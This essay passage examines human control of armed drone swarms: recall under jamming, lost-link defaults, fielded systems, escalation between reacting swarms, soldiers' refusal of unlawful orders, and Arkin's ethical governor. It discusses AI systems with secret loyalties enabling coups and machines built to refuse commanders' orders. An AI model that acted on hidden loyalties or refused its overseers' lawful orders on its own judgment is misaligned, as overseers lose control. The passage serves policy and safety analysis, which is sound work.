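Recalling one drone may not cancel its task. If the operator orders drone D1 to turn back, a group that shares out its work by auction may treat D1's target as free and give it to D2. An order that removes the target from the group's list avoids this, as long as every drone receives it.

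### When jamming splits a group

Suppose an operator sends eight drones against eight vehicles, and a jammer cuts three of them off from the operator and the other five drones. The operator then sees children among the vehicles and recalls the whole group. Five drones turn back, but the three that were cut off still have the old plan.

The three drones may not even keep to the old plan. Consensus algorithms allow part of a group to reach its own agreement, and the three can't detect whether the other five, now silent, are jammed, destroyed or returning to base. If their software treats silence as loss, they will redistribute the missing drones' targets among themselves. With one warhead each, they can still hit only three vehicles, but these may not be the three the operator last saw on the screen. The ability to make up for losses makes a group hard to defeat, but it also makes the group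 hard to recall in part.

The operator meanwhile hears nothing from the three drones. They may never have received the order, or they may be carrying it out and the jammer blocked their replies. Computer scientists call a version of this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

Larger groups make a complete recall less likely. If each drone has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an order, all the drones in a group of ten will receive it about 60 per cent of the time, but in a group of thirty only about 21 per cent. Sending the order three times would almost solve this if the attempts were independent, but under jamming, a drone that missed the first message is probably still within the jammer's range for the third.

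Some systems store messages and pass them on when a link returns. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes such a design. Its drones share what they have detected whenever they have a radio link, so their pictures of the battlefield differ for a while and then converge. This works well for the position of a parked radar vehicle, which may be just as useful ten minutes later, but a recall that arrives that late is useless.

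Making attacks depend on a permission that expires is more reliable. The operator's equipment could renew the permission every 20 seconds, and a drone that received no renewal for a minute would have to stop attacking. The operator would recall the group by stopping the renewals, and a drone cut off by jamming would stop too. A minute is still too long to save the bus in the first example, and the enemy can now stop the attack with a jammer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the drone does after it stops attacking.

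### What a drone does when it loses its link

In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, writes that the usual options for a drone that loses its link are to continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land, depending on the mission. People approve the choice before the flight. An armed drone could also keep searching but hold its fire.

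| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | A jammer is enough to defeat the attack, and the enemy may follow the drone back to its crew | Low, mainly from crashes on the way |
| **Wait** | The drone uses up its battery and is easy to shoot down while it circles | Low at first, but it may come down with its warhead where it was waiting |
| **Hold fire and keep searching** | The army loses the strike, but may recover what the drone saw | Much the same as for waiting, spread over a larger area |
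| **Continue the attack** | Lowest | Highest, and it grows as the last human look at the target gets older |

Returning isn't always possible. A one-way attack drone with a range of 100 kilometres can't get home once it has flown more than 50.

No single default for a lost link suits a whole mission. If a person has approved an attack on a particular tank and the link fails ten seconds before impact, the drone that continues is carrying out a human decision based on current information. If the link fails before the drone has found anything, a drone that continues will select a target alone. It therefore seems best for the drone to hold fire until someone approves a target, and after that to continue only for a short time. Hellander's warning that targeting from "a partial or stale picture is risky" supports this. He also distinguishes operating without a connection, which is a technical property,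 from operating without human authority, which is a political, legal and ethical decision.

The default also changes what the enemy achieves by jamming. Jamming protects the target if the drones are set to return when they lose contact. If they are set to continue, jamming doesn't stop the attack, and a town that uses it may be cutting off the only person who could call the drones back.

The drone used in an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no visible radio link to its operators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports, from a New York Times investigation, that Russian operators launched the Molniya drone towards a petrol station and let its software choose the final aim point. Its code listed the kinds of object it should attack. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its way in and killed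 three people sheltering below. It was flying with about half a dozen others, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of them emitted any radio traffic.

A drone that transmits nothing can still receive signals, so its silence doesn't prove that a recall was impossible. But it can't send a warning before it attacks, and operators need that warning to use a veto. The operators had also chosen the petrol station as a target, and might not have called off that attack even if they could. A working link would have helped most with the apartment building, because a pilot watching the approach might have steered the drone around it.

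Attackers sometimes cut the link themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. The New York Times investigation lends it some support, as it also describes Ukrainian quadcopters killing soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If the report is right, people chose to give up the veto before the attack began, rather than having a default forced on them by jamming.

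### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a drone in Sweden, supplied by BAE Systems Bofors and running software from Scaleout, selected and struck a target by itself. It searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, citing Ars Technica. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

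Amir reports that the pilot didn't need to step in and that the link stayed up throughout. The timings leave up to two minutes between the search and the strike. One pilot watching one drone could use that time to decide whether to veto the strike, so a veto was much easier here than in the 15-second example. This case also didn't test what happens when the link is lost, although the drone apparently didn't need the link.

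Scaleout's post describes a test at Karlskoga, at minus 18 degrees Celsius, in which the drone pursued its target with no network connection and no operator in the loop. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate demonstration. But Hellander told TechRadar that the company's public demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors also took place at minus 18 degrees "without connectivity", so the two may be the same event. If so, the accounts conflict over whether there was a link, unless Hellander meant only that the recognition software didn't use it.

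The post gives more detail about the obstacles to a veto. The drone ranks its targets continuously and can switch to a more important one that comes into view without the operator's approval. An operator who has just judged one vehicle an acceptable target may therefore be watching an attack on another. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last recorded position and resumes the pursuit when it recognises the target again, so an operator who sees it turn away can't assume that the attack is over.

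### Helsing's claims for the HX-2

The HX-2 is a one-way attack drone made by the German company Helsing. In *HX-2*, Helsing claims the drone can find, re-identify and engage targets "even without a signal or a continuous data connection". The company also promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop for all critical decisions".

These claims are hard to combine, because an operator who can't reach the drone is not on the loop. The promise can hold only if the person makes every critical decision before the link fails. This fits Calibre Defence's account, in which the drone follows its target through the final phase if jamming disrupts the link. Calibre Defence adds that Helsing could technically let the drone decide to attack as well, but leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons. Yet according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, Helsing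 regards the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator on the loop that can complete missions without human input. A buyer would need to know which decisions the drone can still make after the link fails.

The combat evidence is mixed. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation about tests by Ukraine's 14th regiment of drone forces. Trud's *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing*, a Bulgarian account of the report, says jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators, according to three people, and that the drones lacked some of the AI tools meant to help them fly without a pilot. Helsing rejected most of the findings and called the documented results of the first flights promising, according to a Polish account, Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie*. If the presentation was accurate,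 the drones didn't yet have all the software the idea requires, so the tests don't show that the idea fails.

By October 2026 the reports were better. Janes, citing Ukrainian defence sources, wrote that the HX-2 had flown thousands of missions in the previous year and strongly resisted jamming. 24tv.ua's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* relays this, along with a warning from analysts at Defense Express that outsiders can hardly verify it. It also mentions a closed control channel whose characteristics Helsing keeps secret. The operator keeps a veto if the drone resists jamming because its radio link is better, but may lose the ability to call the drone off if it resists because it no longer needs the link.

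Germany's procurement office said in November that the HX-2 had completed trials with live warheads, but firm orders cover only qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). A successful explosion on a test range does not show how the drone behaves when it loses contact. Army Recognition notes that decoys, camouflage and bad weather can still affect its performance. The drone is most exposed to these when nobody can see its picture and correct it.

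### Lockheed Martin's defensive wall

Lockheed Martin (2026) claims that a group of its defensive drones remained effective after two of them temporarily lost their connection. At a US Army event called T-REX, a truck-mounted launcher released the drones, which formed a three-dimensional barrier in front of an approaching group. The barrier changed shape "with minimal human input" as the other group moved, split up or accelerated.

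The company doesn't give the size of the group, the length of the interruption or its measure of effectiveness. Losing two drones out of five would be a much harder test than losing two out of fifty. A wall is also a forgiving task, since a drone that stays in place is still useful and endangers hardly anyone.

One operator managed the group and decided when to switch from blocking to terminal guidance, in which the drones can lock on to individual aircraft and intercept them. The operator makes this decision at a sensible point, before the drones do anything irreversible. But a drone that loses contact just after the switch won't receive an order to go back to blocking. If the approaching aircraft turn out to be friendly, that drone could still intercept them, and an interruption in contact during the blocking phase reveals little about this danger.

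### When two groups react to each other

A veto is even less likely to arrive in time if the other side's machines are also reacting. Suppose countries A and B each keep a group of drones near their shared border, and each group sends forward two drones for every one the other has sent. Each reaction takes three seconds. A gust of wind pushes one of A's drones across the border. B's group sends two drones, A's sends four, and so on, until B has 32 drones forward after 15 seconds. If A's operator needs 14 seconds to issue a veto, 16 of A's drones are already forward when it takes effect, and B's operator has to stop B's drones separately.

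Neither group has malfunctioned. Whether the confrontation grows depends on the product of the two response rates. Here each side answers one drone with two, so every exchange multiplies the numbers by four. If B sent only two drones for every five of A's, the product would be 0.8 and the confrontation would die away, even though A's rule hadn't changed. Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races mathematically in the first half of the twentieth century, found similarly that rivalry grows without limit if the sides' reactions to each other outweigh their restraint. One cautious side can be enough to prevent a spiral. But neither side knows the other's rule, so A's engineers can test their own software thoroughly without ever seeing the spiral.

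Concern about real swarms rests more on argument than on observation. Hälterlein cites James Johnson's work for the view that interactions between swarms raise the risk of unpredictable events and escalation. An article in Small Wars Journal warns of a battlefield "flash crash" like the one in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everybody, but two armies have no common authority to stop both groups of drones.

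RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a war game it ran. A war game shows that the players find such escalation plausible, but it can't show how likely this escalation is, because the designers decide how fast the machines act and what the players learn about them.

The mechanism requires two groups that react to each other. Lockheed Martin's wall already repositions itself whenever the opposing group moves, so the mechanism would be complete if that group also reacted to the wall.

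Defenders of such systems can reply that a commander doesn't need to intervene quickly if the possible harm is limited from the start. Suppose each side in the border example has 40 drones with one small warhead each, confined to an empty strip five kilometres wide and to 20 minutes of flight. At worst, 80 warheads explode in that strip, however badly the two groups interact. A timer and a boundary built into each drone also work without a radio link, so they are more dependable than a veto when nobody can reach the machines.

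This reply is strong on direct damage, provided that the drones' positioning is accurate and the strip really is empty. It is weaker on how people react afterwards, because a government that loses 40 drones in a few minutes, without knowing whether the other side intended it, may retaliate with missiles, and the boundary in the drones' software does not apply to those.

The limit on munitions also has to cover the launchers. In Lockheed Martin's system, the launcher releases the defensive drones automatically when the radar detects a hostile group. If the launchers are reloaded and keep firing, a limit on each group's munitions doesn't limit how many groups take off. Requiring a person to authorise every further launch would give the two sides time to find out what had happened. But a hostile group flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in a minute, so there is time for this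 only if the radar detects the group far enough away.

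## Disagreement and refusal among human operators

A veto that reaches every drone is useless if the operator doesn't send it. Sending it is fairly easy when the drones have made a mistake, because the commander will probably be grateful. It is harder when the commander wants the attack to go ahead and the operator thinks the attack is wrong.

### Five ways to disagree with an order

Suppose a commander orders an operator to send twelve armed drones to destroy every lorry at a depot, and the operator suspects that aid workers use some of the lorries.

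The operator can report the suspicion and accept whatever the commander decides. An army loses little by allowing this, since the commander may learn something and keeps full authority. Reporting fails if the commander already knows about the aid workers and doesn't care.

The operator can also delay, for example by asking for a fresh picture of the depot. This allows time for new information without accusing anyone. Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that US Army doctrine suggests asking the superior for clarification. But a commander may mistake delay for incompetence, and if the software counts no response as approval, an operator who delays approves the attack by default.

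An operator ordered to attack "every lorry" may reinterpret this as "every military lorry" and set the drones accordingly. Mission command encourages such reinterpretation, as when the captain holds fire because the people at the ford turn out to be refugees. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, treats disciplined initiative as a duty. The resulting attack serves the commander's purpose better than the literal order would have. However, if a subordinate only pretends to misunderstand, the commander will plan around an attack that won't happen.

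If the operator openly refuses, the army has to give up the attack or find someone else to carry it out, but the commander knows about the refusal and can reconsider the order. Obstruction prevents other people from carrying out the order, for instance by locking the controls or draining the batteries. It is the only form of dissent that still works after someone else has agreed to obey. It is also the most dangerous to an army, because an operator who can secretly disable drones can do so in a battle that the army is right to fight.

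### The law on unlawful orders

Military law presumes that orders are lawful. Under the American rules that Maurer describes, anyone who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at their own risk, unless the order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. If the army prosecutes, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses finds out only afterwards whether the refusal was lawful.

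American writers disagree about whether there is also a legal duty to refuse. Carpenter and Santoso, in *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, write that the military code requires troops to disobey unlawful orders. Maurer finds a strong professional expectation to do so, but no criminal penalty simply for obeying an unlawful order. The disagreement matters little for atrocities, because a court can convict a soldier of murder even if the soldier was ordered to commit it. The order is a defence only if the soldier didn't know it was unlawful and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" wouldn't have known either. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, traces the clarity of this rule to the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for his part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam.

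An Israeli military court gave the best-known account of the kind of order a soldier should recognise as unlawful. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages at about half an hour's notice, with orders to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. Villagers from Kafr Qasim who had been at work did not know about the curfew, and the police killed nearly fifty of them, including women and children, as they came home. In most of the neighbouring villages, commanders with the same order let latecomers go home. In 1958 the court held that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying over it, and that a soldier need not be a lawyer to see the flag, because the wrongness of the order strikes the eye and revolts the heart. The court convicted eight men, all of whom were free within two years.

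Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, contains a similar test. As the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute* sets out, a superior's order excuses a defendant only if three conditions all hold:

- The defendant had a legal obligation to obey.
- The defendant didn't know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence mainly concerns war crimes. The article was a compromise, because some negotiators wanted no defence of superior orders at all, which was the Nuremberg tribunal's position. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the laws of war, defended that position until his death, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). The court first dealt with the defence in the Al Hassan case, in only three pages.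 The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* calls this "a rocky start". An operator will therefore find little guidance in the case law.

These tests work best when an order specifies whom to harm. "Shoot anyone who comes home late" is manifestly unlawful, but "search this area and destroy military vehicles" is not. If a group of drones given the second order then targets a school bus, the operator's order was lawful but its execution has become unlawful. The operator then has a duty to stop an attack already in progress, and the rules about refusing orders give little guidance on how quickly a person must notice the problem.

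In Maurer's example, a superior orders a drone operator to fire at a boat carrying alleged drug smugglers. The US government maintains that such strikes are legal, but most of the experts Maurer surveys consider them illegal. The order comes down the proper chain of command and relates to a military mission, so the official description of a lawful order gives the operator no reason to refuse it. Maurer thinks soldiers are least likely to question an order when the person giving it has a much higher rank, when they trust that person, and when the task is routine. Software for directing drones makes tasks more routine, because attacking an aid convoy takes the same few clicks as attacking a column of tanks.

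He proposes that Congress define "unlawful order" and make it an offence to obey one. A definition would help an officer planning an operation. But an operator with six seconds to judge a target might then be prosecuted whether they obeyed or refused.

### What Thompson and Petrov had

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, was flying low over the village with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. They marked wounded civilians with smoke so that medics would find them, then saw soldiers shoot the wounded. Thompson landed and argued with Lieutenant William Calley, without success. Later he landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers advancing on them, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly the villagers out. His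 furious report back at base helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right, because sunlight reflected from high clouds had misled the satellites. (His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so it is uncertain how close the world came to nuclear war.)

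Thompson obstructed soldiers from another unit, and Petrov gave advice that contradicted a machine, so neither man refused an order in the strict sense. But both had four things that any dissenter needs, and an operator directing a group of drones may lack some of them.

The first is knowledge. Thompson could see who was dying and that nobody was shooting back. Petrov was an engineer who knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. An operator of autonomous machines may see only symbols on a map and not know what the commander knows about the target. The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* describes a similar difficulty for an American who loaded weapons onto aircraft in the Caribbean without knowing whether the crews would use them against civilians.

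A dissenter also needs time. The killing at My Lai went on for hours, and Petrov had several minutes. A swarm operator has plenty of time before launch but doesn't yet know what the drones will find. Once a drone has picked a target, the operator knows more but may have only 15 seconds to object.

Standing means other people have to take the objection seriously. Calley outranked Thompson but wasn't his commander, and Thompson had charge of his own aircraft. Petrov's job was to say whether an alarm was real. An operator answers directly to the commander who wants the attack, and might be a corporal whose only training was a course on the software. But an operator who knows the drones better than anyone else in the room has some of Petrov's authority. That is a good argument for training operators to understand how the system fails.

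Finally, the dissenter needs some physical means of stopping the action. Thompson had a helicopter, two gunners and a radio. Petrov controlled what went into his report. An operator in the loop can withhold approval, but one on the loop has to get a stop order through any jamming. A pilot can refuse to attack by flying past the target, but if an operator on the loop just stops working, the machines may attack anyway.

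### What American troops say they would do

Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty US troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. They asked the troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words and to say whether they would obey particular orders.

Only 9 per cent of the troops said they would "obey any order", while another 9 per cent didn't know and 2 per cent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) announced that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the law, which is the share left after those three groups. In the written answers, 26 per cent gave harming civilians, unprompted, as an example of an order they would have to disobey.

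The results were worse for specific acts. Given a list of acts that international law forbids, 45 per cent chose shooting unarmed civilians as so obviously unlawful that they would have to disobey, and 37 per cent chose torturing prisoners, according to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025). Many who knew the general rule evidently didn't apply it to cases that should be easy.

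The order of the questions also affected the answers. When the troops first had to say whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said they would. When they first had to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, the share fell to 56 per cent. Telling them that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

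This result is encouraging for control station designers, because a reminder before a mission is easy to add. But the effect might wear off after an operator has seen the same reminder many times. And if answering one question beforehand changes so many of these intentions, people hold them loosely.

UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter herself calling it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Refusing on duty can lead to prison and the contempt of friends, which survey respondents don't risk by saying they would refuse. But somebody who sees a child on the screen may refuse an order that sounded acceptable in a questionnaire. The survey therefore doesn't measure how likely a real operator is to refuse.

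Some troops said they would confront their superiors. Others said they would ask questions, create diversions, desert or become "violently ill". If many of a hundred pilots reported sick, their commander might suspect that they objected to the order. A single operator's illness would not raise that suspicion, and a colleague would take over.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose each person would refuse a certain bad order with probability 2 per cent. If a hundred pilots each fly one drone and decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

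1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If a hundred pilots each fly one drone, two refuse on average, so two drones stay behind. If one operator directs all hundred drones, the average is still two, because the operator refuses one time in fifty and then withholds all hundred.

The better arrangement for stopping an attack depends on how many drones the attack can lose and still succeed. If losing five would ruin it, a hundred pilots would stop it 5 per cent of the time and the operator 2 per cent. If it would take six, the pilots would stop it only 1.5 per cent of the time, making the operator the better check. In an attack on a crowded market, where even ten drones would be a catastrophe, the two pilots who typically refuse would do little to protect the people there.

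But refusals are not independent. All the pilots may have had the same training and heard the same lie in the same briefing. Suppose the briefing convinces everybody nine times out of ten, and the tenth time the truth leaks out and each person refuses with probability 20 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent per person, but the distribution is very different:

| Drones that stay behind | 100 independent pilots | 100 pilots with a shared briefing | One operator |
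|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| At least five | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| At least six | 1.5% | 10% | 2% |
| All 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2% |

The shared briefing makes it much less likely that anyone refuses, but when someone does, about twenty pilots refuse together. Armies find this much harder to deal with than two isolated objectors.

People also influence one another directly. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied cases of troops who disobeyed illegal orders, and Carpenter and Santoso report her finding that when some disobey, even indirectly, others more easily find the courage to do so. She found that open refusal was the most effective kind. A pilot who says "there are children down there" also gives the others information they may not have had. Fear can spread too, and a commander who arrests the first objector may deter others from refusing. A lone operator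 has no colleagues to influence or be influenced by in these ways.

The operator has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the order only if the commander cannot replace an operator who refuses. If a second operator takes over and decides independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.04 per cent, and the replacement delays the army by perhaps five minutes. The commander can also choose an operator in advance who will do anything, since it is easier to find one such person than a hundred.

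People who obey an order to attack can still report the attack afterwards. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent with a hundred pilots and 1 per cent with a single operator. A commander who expects a report may not give the order. Drones can record far more than a pilot remembers, so a swarm could in principle leave better evidence than a hundred people would. The recordings help only if the commander can't delete them and somebody outside the unit sees them.

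### Fewer people and unlawful rule

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this reasoning to whole states in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it by force, has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, warn others or stay at home. If AI systems can do their work, a very small group could take power without persuading them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry especially about systems built to be loyal to particular leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

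A ruler who wants to use 10,000 drones against protesters needs 10,000 willing people if each drone has a pilot. If the drones coordinate with each other so that one operator can control a hundred, the ruler needs only a hundred people and could choose the most loyal in the army.

History gives this argument some support. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed. But the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused in 1989 to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government replaced him, imprisoned him and sent his army in anyway. His refusal could have saved the protesters only if the people below him had refused too.

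There is also a good case for machines that obey, because human disobedience produces atrocities and mutinies. Soldiers have murdered and raped civilians against orders, and a coup usually begins with officers disobeying their government. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group turned its weapons on the Russian army and marched towards Moscow. Drones that carry out only authorised orders would do none of this, so an elected government might reasonably prefer them to troops who decide for themselves which orders to obey. Shulkitas calls a force quick to refuse "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity", but sees danger on both sides.

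Both kinds of disobedience occurred in the failed coup in Algiers in April 1961. French generals seized the city in defiance of President de Gaulle, and many conscripts, who had heard him on their transistor radios, refused to follow the generals. If the generals had controlled machines instead of conscripts, de Gaulle would have found it much harder to stop them.

The case for obedient machines also assumes that the people who control them are the right ones. Concentrating control doesn't abolish mutiny. Suppose one person in a thousand would turn their weapons on innocent people. With a hundred pilots, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that somebody misuses one drone. With one operator, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody misuses a hundred. Small crimes become rarer, but a single mutineer has a small air force. This seems a bad trade wherever a hundred drones can do something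 that no government could repair afterwards, such as killing a cabinet. (Designers might instead build some capacity for refusal into the machines, which raises different problems.)

### Two-person consent

A rule that two people must agree before the drones attack protects against both rogue operators and bad orders. If one person in a thousand would attack without orders, two independent people would both do so only one time in a million. The protection against bad orders is weaker. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing a bad order, the two will stop the attack about 4 per cent of the time, or 3.6 per cent if they heard the same briefing. Two people are also about twice as likely as one to block a lawful attack by mistake.

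The United States puts two officers in each nuclear missile launch centre, mainly so that neither can launch alone. If they refuse a genuine order, other centres can launch the same missiles. An army that wants the second person to be able to stop an order needs a different rule, which should give that person a separate source of information and a different superior. If either person refuses, their replacement should see the reasons before deciding.

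The Cove suggests that a unit's rule should specify the second person's rank, the longest delay they may cause, and whether the attack goes ahead if that time runs out without an answer.

### Lawyers with a veto

In The Cove's ninety-second scenario, the legal officer only advises. An army could give that officer a veto, but thirty seconds is hardly enough time to form a legal opinion, and a lawyer who vetoed every doubtful case would soon lose the job. The veto would work better if it applied to the order itself, before launch, when the officer has time to examine the area, the permitted kinds of target, and what the drones do by default if they lose their link. It would then cover all the strikes that follow.

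A lawyer's veto is a weaker check if the lawyer isn't independent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the senior lawyers of the US Army and Air Force in February 2025, claiming that they would be "roadblocks". Huber, a retired colonel, warns in the column *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?* that leaders may press lawyers to approve decisions already made. Huber adds that a lawyer's reassurance doesn't remove the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. But a lawyer's approval would make refusal harder for an operator who has only doubts, so a legal adviser who yields to pressure from leaders could be worse than none.

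### Protecting people who object

In *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. American law protects lawful complaints to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within the forces, but it doesn't protect an operator who refuses an order and turns out to be wrong.

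Protection for dissenters also has to be predictable. Major Jason Watson of the US Air Force publicly called for President Trump's impeachment in July 2026. By 21 September he had spent 35 days in solitary confinement, according to Military Times' *Air Force major who called for Trump’s impeachment requests special court-martial* (2026). Stuart Scheller, a Marine officer who publicly attacked his leaders over the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, spent nine days in confinement, and Hegseth later gave him a senior post. Both cases concern public protest, which armies restrict for good reasons, and neither man refused a strike. Still, an operator who sees such cases may conclude that the treatment of dissenters depends on whom they offended.

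Many people who object prefer to leave the military. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps American troops apply for release as conscientious objectors, normally assists about 50 a year. It has assisted about 140 since the war with Iran began in February 2026, The New Republic reports. Calls to another hotline doubled in March and April, according to Mann-Shafir in *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*. These are small numbers in a force of more than a million, and they come from groups that support objectors.

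Leaving does more for an operator's conscience than for the army's conduct, because those who remain are on average less likely to refuse orders. An army that needs thousands of pilots may have to make changes to keep those with doubts, but one that needs only a few dozen operators can let them go.

### Recorded objections

Shulkitas proposes that an officer with a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order send the commander a written dissent, copied to an inspector general. The dissent doesn't stop the order, and the commander still decides, so a mistaken objection does little damage. One officer usually sees only part of what is going on, but the inspector general can compare reports from several officers.

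The idea suits drone operators, though they would need something faster than a letter. An operator could press a button that marks a strike as doubtful and saves the picture and the order, then explain the objection later. If three reviewers each mark one strike near the same clinic, somebody who sees all three marks can notice the danger to the clinic. The button should not replace the veto, however. An operator who sees a bus beside the target needs to stop the strike, but might be tempted to log an objection and let it go ahead.

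A copy of an operator's report has to go outside the chain of command. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, reported the killings at My Lai on the day they happened, but the brigade commander who investigated concluded that about twenty civilians had died by accident. The army opened a serious investigation only a year later, after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress.

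## Whether a machine should be able to refuse an order

When one operator replaces a hundred pilots, fewer people can refuse an order. Designers could try to make up for this by building machines that can refuse. Whether that would be a safeguard or a defect depends partly on what "refusal" means.

### Four kinds of refusal

Suppose a commander orders a drone to strike a lorry, and the lorry is parked beside a clinic.

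| | What the drone does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed limit** | Never fires inside a boundary drawn around the clinic | Whoever drew the boundary |
| **Request for confirmation** | Holds fire, reports the clinic and waits for an answer | The operator |
| **Refusal with an override** | Declines, and fires only if authorised people formally overrule it | Whoever holds the override |
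| **Refusal without an override** | Declines, whatever anyone orders | Whoever wrote the rule |

A fixed limit is the simplest of the four, because the drone only has to compare positions with a map. It works even if the software can't tell a clinic from a barracks, but it doesn't protect a clinic that nobody marked on the map. The other three need software that can recognise a problem with the order.

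When a machine asks for confirmation, the commander keeps authority, but the operator has a longer queue of requests to answer. If the machine can refuse and no one can override it, authority moves from the commander to whoever wrote the rule, possibly an engineer who wrote it years earlier and has never heard of this clinic.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known machinery for refusal. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a lethal autonomous machine has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Their design includes an "ethical governor", a program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that carry it out. It makes four checks:

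1. The machine must have identified the target with enough certainty for the mission.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition taken from the laws of war or the mission's rules.
3. At least one of the mission's rules must require the attack. It isn't enough that the attack is allowed.
4. The governor then looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least damage to its surroundings.

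If an attack fails a check, the machine holds fire and reports the reason.

One test scenario came from a 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb a group of Taliban in a cemetery. In the re-enactment, the mission's rules required an attack on the fighters, but the laws of war protect cultural property, and the software correctly told the user about both. This tested the easier part of the problem, applying rules to facts already supplied. The design assumes that a machine can tell fighters from civilians accurately enough. If the machine mistakes mourners in an open field for fighters, the governor will find no prohibition and let it fire.

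People can override the governor in either direction, but making the machine fire is harder than stopping it. To make it fire against the governor's advice, two authorised people have to agree, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge an explanation of each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The operator can stop the machine from firing without a second person's agreement or an explanation.

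This asymmetry is sensible. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against the override that permits firing and think it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". If the override stays in, using the immediate superior as the second person is a weakness, because that superior may have given the bad order.

The override can also cause a strike that the operator meant to stop. In the design, an override reverses the governor's decision, so "fire" becomes "don't fire" and the other way round. Suppose the governor permits a strike, the operator sees a bus and presses the override, and a moment later the governor also detects the bus and withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon may fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, provided that the software treats the two overrides as separate commands.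 A stop command that always prevents firing would be safer.

### A robot at the edge of a table

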